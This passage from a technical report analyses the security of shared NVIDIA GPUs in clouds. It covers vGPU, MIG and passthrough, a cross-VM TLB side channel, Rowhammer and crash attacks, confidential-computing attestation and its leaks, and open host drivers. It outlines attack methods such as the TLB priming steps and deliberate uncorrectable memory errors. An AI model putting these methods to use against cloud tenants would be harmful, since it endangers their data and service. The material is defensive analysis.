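*Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that did cross a virtual machine boundary. The researchers used time-sliced vGPU on KVM to divide an A10 among virtual machines, each with 8 GB of GPU memory. The attacker controlled one virtual machine, and the victim used a Windows desktop in another.

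Time slicing rules out many side channels because the two guests never use the GPU at the same moment. But the TLB keeps its contents when the GPU switches guests, so the attack can work in turns:

1. During its own turn, the attacker's program fills the TLB with its own translations.
2. The victim's turn begins, and its work replaces some of them.
3. When the attacker's turn comes again, its program measures which translations are missing.

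Different websites make the GPU do different amounts and kinds of work, so they leave different patterns. After training on visits to 100 websites, the attacker's classifier correctly identified the victim's website in 91% of visits. In a smaller test, the attack correctly picked an opponent's hiding place from six options on each of four maps in the video game Counter-Strike 2.

The researchers used their own server, but they chose the A10 because public clouds commonly use it for vGPU. They also measured time slices on vGPU machines they rented from Microsoft Azure and Vultr and concluded that both used the same scheduling policy as their server. The attack did not exploit a flaw in the vGPU manager, and it gave no access to the victim's memory or to the host.

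NVIDIA decided the leak was not a bug but said newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better. On existing cards, the vGPU software could stop the leak by emptying the TLB after every turn. Each guest would then have to look up its translations again, and Jin and colleagues think the slowdown may be too large for commercial use.

### Which results apply to vGPU, MIG-backed vGPU and passthrough

| Attack | Boundary crossed | Time-sliced vGPU | MIG-backed vGPU | Passthrough |
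|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUBreach | Process | Published method needs UVM, which is normally off | Untested | Attacker gains only their own guest |
| GPUThor | Process | Untested, but a crash could affect every tenant | Untested | Attacker can crash the GPU they rent |
| MIG translation buffer, 2023 | MIG partition | Jin and colleagues showed a similar leak | Plausible on Ampere | Doesn't apply |
| Gu and colleagues | MIG partition | Unlikely, since guests take turns | Untested but plausible | Doesn't apply |
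| PAGE404 | MIG partition, between containers | Not available on the GH200 | Not available on the GH200 | Doesn't apply |
| Jin and colleagues | Virtual machine | Shown on an A10 | Untested | Doesn't apply |

Passthrough avoids nearly all of these attacks because no other tenant uses the GPU. A tenant who repeated GPUBreach would gain control of only their own guest's kernel. The attack still matters when a company rents such a guest and lets several of its users or customers run containers there, since one of them could take over the whole guest.

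Passthrough doesn't protect the card itself. The GPU permanently retires a memory row after an uncorrectable error, and after nine such errors in one bank, or 512 in total, it can report a fault serious enough to warrant return to the manufacturer. A malicious tenant could in principle leave a card in that state, though no such case is public. Passthrough also doesn't prevent leaks between virtual machines if a connection between GPUs stays active, as Zhang and colleagues found with NVLink on Google Cloud.

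#### Could Rowhammer cross between time-sliced vGPUs?

GPUBreach leaves out vGPU and MIG on the grounds that both are mainly used on server cards with HBM, a different kind of memory on which nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer. This is a weak reason to consider vGPU safe, because the A10, which Jin and colleagues call the usual choice for vGPU in public clouds, has GDDR6 memory like the A6000. It is unknown whether Rowhammer also flips bits on the A10.

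GPUBreach's use of UVM is a better reason, because NVIDIA disables UVM when several time-sliced vGPUs share a card. Jin and colleagues found that a guest can get 64 KB pages without UVM, through a graphics interface. But by the same arithmetic as before, filling a page-table region with these pages takes 16 GB, and A10 vGPUs commonly have only 4 to 12 GB. GPUBreach also used UVM to detect when the driver had created a new page table. An attacker would therefore need a new method, though finding one may be possible.

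A successful GPUBreach attack would be more serious on a vGPU server than under passthrough. On a vGPU server, the host runs the kernel driver that reads the GSP's messages, so GPUBreach's last stage could let a guest attack the host.

Crashing a shared card may be much easier, because a double bit flip in the attacker's own memory is enough to cause an uncorrectable error. If a vGPU server handles these errors the way the A6000 did in the GPUThor tests, one tenant could stop the work of every tenant on the card. No one has publicly tested this under vGPU.

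#### MIG-backed vGPU

The leak that Gu and colleagues found probably works between guests with MIG-backed vGPUs, because it arises inside the GPU and the attacker only has to run ordinary programs and time them. The 2023 translation-buffer attack may already have crossed a virtual machine boundary, since Jin and colleagues mention, though only in passing, that programs from different virtual machines ran in parallel in its setting.

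PAGE404 can't be tested this way on the GH200 because NVIDIA's vGPU software doesn't support Arm systems. Giving each guest its own driver would remove the shared driver that causes some of the delays, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues suspect that the vGPU manager could cause similar delays.

The most direct evidence comes from MIGraine, another 2026 paper, by the three researchers whom NVIDIA credits for the uninitialized-pointer flaw of October 2025. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, the paper demonstrates a leak through page faults between MIG partitions even when each partition is a separate vGPU. Giving each tenant a virtual machine with its own MIG partition therefore does not hide all of its activity from its neighbors. Whether a tenant in that arrangement could corrupt a neighbor's memory with Rowhammer remains untested.

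## Confidential computing and open host drivers as ways to trust less

Confidential computing encrypts a guest's data so that a compromised host can't read it. Open host drivers would replace part of NVIDIA's closed host software with smaller code that outsiders can inspect. Both still rely on closed firmware in the GPU. A customer can also avoid sharing a server with other customers by renting a whole one, but this is expensive for anyone who needs only one or two GPUs.

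### Which code is open and which is closed

NVIDIA publishes the source code for nvTrust, its confidential computing tools, and for its ordinary Linux kernel driver, including the part that handles unified virtual memory (UVM). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, found that most of the rest is closed. NVIDIA distributes the CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver only as compiled files. Both run inside the guest virtual machine, so their bugs mainly threaten the tenant who uses them. The closed code that matters most to other tenants is the vGPU manager and the GPU's firmware.

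Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* describes the vGPU manager as proprietary and available only to subscribers through NVIDIA's licensing portal. On VMware, the plugin is a library, libnvidia-vgx.so. Log lines in Broadcom's *vGPU Power-on Failure with libnvidia-vgx.so on NVIDIA H20 GPUs* show that VMware loads it into the host process that runs the virtual machine.

| Code | Where it runs | Source | Public measure of size |
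|---|---|---|---|
| VFIO | Host kernel | Open | Module of about 33,000 bytes |
| NVIDIA's kernel driver | Host kernel | Open for the ordinary driver, but the vGPU package is proprietary | Main module of about 14.3 million bytes |
| vGPU plugin | Host process, and the GSP on newer GPUs | Closed | No line count |
| GSP firmware | GPU | Closed | Files of tens of megabytes, no line count |
| Nova-core, NVIDIA's new Linux driver | Host kernel | Open | 6,872 lines of code in December 2025 |

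These figures aren't exactly comparable, partly because a compiled file contains data as well as instructions. The number of commands is another rough guide to complexity. Gu, Valdez and colleagues extracted 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit for the interface between the kernel driver and the GSP. The firmware must correctly handle each type it supports.

### Is closed code the problem?

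Publishing the plugin's source would not by itself make it safe. The KVM flaw CVE-2026-99312 remained for almost four years in open code that many experts read. According to ArchWiki, Intel archived GVT-g, its open-source system for sharing Intel GPUs, with a notice that it had "known security escapes". NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin listed 98 flaws in the display driver, some of them presumably in the kernel code that NVIDIA publishes.

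Closed code makes flaws harder for outsiders to find and slows operators' response. Qian had to reconstruct the plugin's behavior from the compiled program before looking for bugs. Operators of an open hypervisor can remove a feature that no customer needs, or apply a fix before the vendor releases one, while vGPU operators usually have to wait for NVIDIA.

The amount of code that reads hostile input probably matters more than whether that code is open. Passthrough removes the vGPU manager from the host, so its bugs can't be exploited there, whether or not its source is published. Open code is most useful when the design is also smaller or safer.

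### How confidential computing protects a guest with a GPU

Ordinary virtualization protects the host from its guests and the guests from one another. Confidential computing also protects a guest from the host. CPU makers introduced it first, with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, and NVIDIA added GPU support with its Hopper generation. The GPU feature works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU side.

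In the threat model that Gu, Valdez and colleagues describe, the attacker may control the host's operating system, hypervisor and boot firmware. The attacker may also watch and change traffic between the CPU and the GPU, replace the GPU's VBIOS, or move the GPU from one virtual machine to another. The protection works roughly like this:

1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the machine's private memory with a key of its own, which the host can't read.
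2. The host assigns a GPU to that machine by passthrough. The GPU has to be in confidential mode, a setting stored on the card that takes effect at the next reset. In this mode, it blocks the host from the protected part of its memory and from most of its control registers.
3. A security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the GSP firmware before the firmware runs.
4. The NVIDIA driver in the guest and the GSP agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. An H100 uses 44 keys.
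5. Software in the guest checks an attestation report from the GPU, a signed record of its firmware and configuration. If the check succeeds, the user can allow the GPU to accept work.
6. To send data, the guest encrypts it and places it in a staging buffer, a region of ordinary memory that the GPU can also read. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into its protected memory. Results return the same way.

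The staging buffer is necessary because the GPU can't read the guest's encrypted memory directly. The host can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext. It also can't replay an old message by copying it back into the buffer, because both sides change a value used in the encryption after each transfer.

#### What attestation proves

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret with measurements of its firmware to produce another key, which it uses to sign the attestation report. The report holds up to 64 measurements, mostly hashes of firmware and settings.

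The guest's software follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of that certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks with an NVIDIA service for revoked certificates in the chain, downloads the expected measurements from another NVIDIA service, and compares them with those in the report.

A match shows that the GPU is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA approved, but not that the firmware is free of bugs. A GPU with a flaw like those in the September bulletin could pass, because the flawed firmware was a genuine NVIDIA release. The report does identify the driver and VBIOS versions, so a tenant can refuse a GPU if either is outdated.

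The tenant therefore no longer has to trust the cloud provider's software with its data, but still has to trust NVIDIA's hardware, firmware, certificates and list of correct measurements.

### What the 2026 study found

Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested one H100 attached to confidential virtual machines on a server with AMD processors. They recorded the traffic between the guest's driver and the GPU, and looked at what an attacker on the host could see or change. They did not recover a tenant's data or model weights, but they found several smaller leaks and some ways to interfere.

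The main encryption worked on the paths the researchers could inspect. Messages between the driver and the GSP have encrypted bodies, but their headers and the pointers that mark the next message are not encrypted. An attacker on the host could follow the pattern of calls, and might also change the pointers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands without being able to read them. The researchers recommend encrypting the headers and pointers too.

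An attacker could also use timing to estimate how much data was moving. In 4,394 memory transfers through the GSP, the largest took noticeably longer than the small ones.

When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends the GPU signed commands to erase it. An attacker can read these commands but can't alter them. The attacker can also tamper with the signal that reports when the erasure is done. In principle, a false signal could make the driver treat memory as erased too early, though the researchers did not demonstrate a data leak this way. They found similar unprotected signals and queue pointers in part of the UVM system, where signatures may still stop an attacker from running altered commands.

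They also measured how well the GPU hides its registers from the host. A program read the whole 16 MB register area four bytes at a time, making about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned a nonzero value other than an error code fell from 7.94% without confidential mode to about 0.02% (1,042 reads) with it. NVIDIA doesn't document what most registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the exposed ones were harmless and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

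The largest gap in the study is CUDA. Its runtime and user-mode driver are closed source, so the researchers could only infer how they protect a program's data and commands. The division of work inside the GPU was also unclear, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents attribute attestation to different processors. Independent experts therefore can't yet verify the whole design, although a tenant can verify a signature on the firmware. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

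### If a neighbor takes over the host

Without confidential computing, a tenant who escapes from a virtual machine and gains control of the host's kernel can normally read every other guest's memory. The attacker may also be able to read GPU memory through registers that the host can reach.

With confidential computing, the attacker sees only encrypted memory and transfers, plus the metadata and timing that the 2026 study described. To read the data itself, the attacker needs another flaw in the CPU's protection, the GPU or the guest's own software. This is a large improvement for a tenant worried mainly about data theft. In a breach like NHN Cloud's, malware on a hypervisor could not simply have copied readable data from a confidential virtual machine's memory. Confidential computing would not have helped a customer whose passwords the intruders had already stolen.

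Several risks remain:

- **Denial of service.** The host can stop the guest, detach its GPU or refuse to run it. The threat model explicitly excludes such attacks.
- **Flaws in GPU firmware.** The GSP holds some of the keys and handles decrypted commands, so an attacker who took it over could undermine the protection from inside.
- **Attacks on the host.** Encrypting one guest's memory doesn't repair the hypervisor. A malicious tenant can still attack it and then harm any guests that lack encryption.
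- **Flaws in the CPU's protection.** Gu, Valdez and colleagues cite eight studies of weaknesses in AMD's system and four of weaknesses in Intel's. If an attacker gets into the confidential virtual machine, the GPU's protection fails too, because that machine controls the GPU.

Confidential computing can also make attacks on the host harder to investigate, because the provider can't inspect the memory of a suspected tenant's confidential virtual machine.

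#### Sharing a GPU, and the cost in speed

Confidential computing usually gives one guest a whole GPU, so the customer can't save money by renting a fraction of one. NVIDIA has applied for a patent on confidential computing with "multi-instancing", which suggests an interest in combining it with partitions like MIG's, but it is unclear whether NVIDIA supported confidential computing with either MIG or vGPU by December 2026. A customer who is offered a confidential share of a GPU should ask what the attestation report covers, since the vGPU manager would be part of the host software that the customer is trying not to trust.

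The researchers' server also didn't support using several GPUs in one confidential machine, although NVIDIA has since developed support for it. Models too large for one card need this.

How much confidential computing slows a program depends on how much data moves between the CPU and the GPU, because each transfer requires encryption and an extra copy. For example, if encryption cut a link's speed from 50 GB per second to 5 GB per second, loading an 80 GB model would take 16 seconds instead of 1.6. Once the model is in GPU memory, a chatbot transfers mostly short pieces of text, so the slowdown could be small. A program that keeps moving data in and out of GPU memory would slow down much more.

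Gu, Valdez and colleagues did not measure performance, but they cite six papers on improving it, which suggests the slowdown is a problem for some workloads. Newer "trusted I/O" features from Intel and AMD should reduce the slowdown by letting an approved device access a confidential machine's memory directly instead of through the staging buffer. The researchers couldn't test these features on their server.

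### NVIDIA's open host driver for Linux

Confidential computing limits what an attacker gains by taking over the host. A smaller, open host driver could make the host harder to take over, and NVIDIA has been proposing one for vGPU since September 2024.

*Introduce NVIDIA GPU Virtualization (vGPU) Support* (Wang, 2024), the first proposal, had 29 patches and added 3,702 lines. About 650 of those lines were definitions from NVIDIA's own headers, which Airlie said the kernel could not use directly. The proposal supported only one virtual machine, on an L40, with a Linux desktop and simple 3D programs. Its stated aim was to give cloud providers and companies a minimal set of host drivers.

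NVIDIA then moved the work to Nova, a new driver written in Rust. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* describes two parts: nova-core, which starts the GSP and exchanges messages with it, and a separate graphics driver, which serves ordinary programs. A vGPU host needs only nova-core and a VFIO driver. The graphics driver can run inside the guest, where a crash affects only that guest instead of the whole server.

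Nova-core grew from 286 lines of code in May 2025 to 6,872 that December, according to Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova Update* (2025). It will grow further because its developers want it to do everything NVIDIA's existing open kernel driver does.

The first vGPU code reached the main Linux kernel on August 21, 2026, for version 7.3, according to the *History log of /linux/drivers/gpu/nova-core/vgpu.rs*. The patch series added 395 lines, by Wang's count. The code checks whether the GPU is set up for vGPU, reserves extra memory for the firmware and starts the GSP in the right mode. It can't yet create a vGPU or run a virtual machine.

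NVIDIA has also posted 13 patches with a vGPU manager and a VFIO driver for Linux and Windows guests, mainly for workstation and data-center cards, according to Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Adds vGPU Support to Open-Source Nova Driver*. Maldonado (2026), in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova*, reported on November 14 that part of the work would go into Linux 7.5 and the rest into 7.6 at the earliest. A new kernel usually comes out every nine or ten weeks, so 7.6 is unlikely to appear before spring 2027. Until then, a company that wants vGPU on Linux still needs the proprietary manager.

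#### Who would still read the guest's messages

In Wang's 2025 diagram of the design, the host software consists of QEMU, the VFIO driver and nova-core, so the closed plugin library would apparently no longer run on the host. QEMU and the VFIO driver would still handle some of the guest's access to its virtual device. The guest's RPC messages would go to the vGPU plugin in the GSP's still-closed firmware. The VFIO driver has to load NVIDIA's binary descriptions of each vGPU type into that firmware.

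Rust for Linux presents the small host driver as an advantage for stability and acknowledges that much of the complexity moves into the firmware. With this design, a bug in a message handler would no longer give a guest immediate control of a process on the server, but it might still give the guest control of the firmware, where the September bulletin listed such bugs.

An attacker in the firmware could then send false messages to the host. GPUBreach reached the server's kernel through a message length that NVIDIA's driver did not check. Rust's ordinary array operations check bounds, so the same mistake would normally stop the operation instead of overwriting memory. In August, Nova's developers also added checks for oversized messages and invalid queue pointers from one of the GPU's other processors. Krummrich (2026), in a reply on *gpu: nova-core*, accepted the vGPU patches with changes,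 including one that makes an address calculation detect overflow.

Rust code can switch off some of Rust's safety checks where it deals directly with hardware, and a memory-safe driver can still give a guest a resource that belongs to someone else. But the host side would be much easier to review than it is now.

An unofficial driver called nvdriver, also written in Rust, was first released on November 29, 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*, reported that it unlocks vGPU on cards where NVIDIA restricts it. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?* examined the code and found that its developers had verified it only on V100 cards. The driver is far too new to rely on for separating tenants.

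### virtio-nvgpu

Nestri Labs, which develops cloud gaming software, took a different approach with virtio-nvgpu. According to Linuxiac's *virtio-nvgpu Brings Shared NVIDIA GPU Access to Linux KVM Guests* (2026), the host's ordinary NVIDIA driver keeps control of the GPU, and a small driver in each guest forwards requests to it. Nestri ran four guests at once on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. It reported about 2% or less overhead for typical game frames.

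Like RemoteFX, this is a form of forwarding, but at a lower level. NVIDIA's user-mode driver, which includes the shader compiler, runs inside the guest. A malformed shader of the kind Talos used against RemoteFX would therefore corrupt memory in the guest, not in a host process.

On the host, the virtual device that receives the guest's requests still reads them, and so does NVIDIA's kernel driver. The kernel driver is the bigger concern because it is large and runs with full privileges. Containers with a GPU expose the same driver. A tenant using virtio-nvgpu has a separate Linux kernel, which blocks attacks on the host's ordinary system calls, but a flaw in the NVIDIA driver could still give that tenant control of the server. A filter that forwards only the requests games need could reduce the risk.

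The project is experimental and does not provide the same isolation as passthrough. It also depends on the exact interface of NVIDIA's driver, which can change with a new version. It isn't yet a serious option for AI work because its CUDA support only covers basic GPU detection. It removes the need for NVIDIA's vGPU license and manager, but users must still trust NVIDIA's code on the host.

### Renting a whole server to one tenant

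If only one tenant uses a server, an escape from a virtual machine doesn't expose another tenant's memory on that server, and the attacks on shared GPU hardware have no other tenant to target. This also holds for undiscovered bugs, in both open and closed code. Fly.io's dedicated GPU servers did not go this far, because several GPU customers could still share one.

| Arrangement | Code outside the guest that reads its input | What control of the host gives an attacker | Main drawback |
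|---|---|---|---|
| vGPU today | Hypervisor, closed plugin, GSP firmware on newer GPUs | Every guest's data | Most closed code |
| vGPU with Nova | Hypervisor, open VFIO driver, closed firmware | Every guest's data | Unfinished |
| virtio-nvgpu | Hypervisor, virtual device, host's NVIDIA driver | Every guest's data | Experimental, weak isolation |
| Confidential machine with passthrough | Hypervisor, firmware of the tenant's own GPU | Metadata, and the power to stop the guest | Slower transfers, whole GPUs only |
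| One tenant's virtual machine on a whole server | Hypervisor, firmware of the tenant's own GPUs | That tenant's data | Payment for idle GPUs |

A tenant who takes over such a server may still be able to attack the provider's management network or leave altered firmware for the next customer. Keeping the tenant in a virtual machine adds a barrier, even when no other tenants share the server. NVIDIA's certification program for Arm systems validates the performance of this kind of arrangement, but not its security. According to NVIDIA, the program covers one virtual machine with all four GPUs and both CPUs of a GB200 compute tray, and three companies' platforms had passed by August 2026.

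The extra cost depends on how many GPUs the customer would have rented anyway. Bitchebe and Balmau quoted AWS prices in 2025 of at least $32.77 an hour for an instance with eight A100s, or about $4.10 per GPU. At that rate, a customer who needs only one GPU but insists on having the whole server would pay about $23,900 for a month of continuous use, compared with about $3,000 for the single GPU. A customer who needs six would pay a third more than necessary, and one who needs all eight would pay nothing extra.

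For large training runs, a single-tenant server is therefore the safer choice and often the normal one. It would cost the most for customers with small or irregular workloads, such as a hospital that runs a modest model a few hours a day. These customers also have the strongest financial reason to use vGPU. A confidential machine with one passed-through GPU may be a reasonable compromise for them if the provider offers it.

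Renting the whole server doesn't protect a customer from the provider's own staff, or from an intruder who enters through the provider's management tools. Confidential computing addresses that risk, so a company with very valuable model weights has reason to both rent the whole server and use confidential computing. The company should still keep backups with another provider, because encryption can't stop an intruder from shutting the server down.
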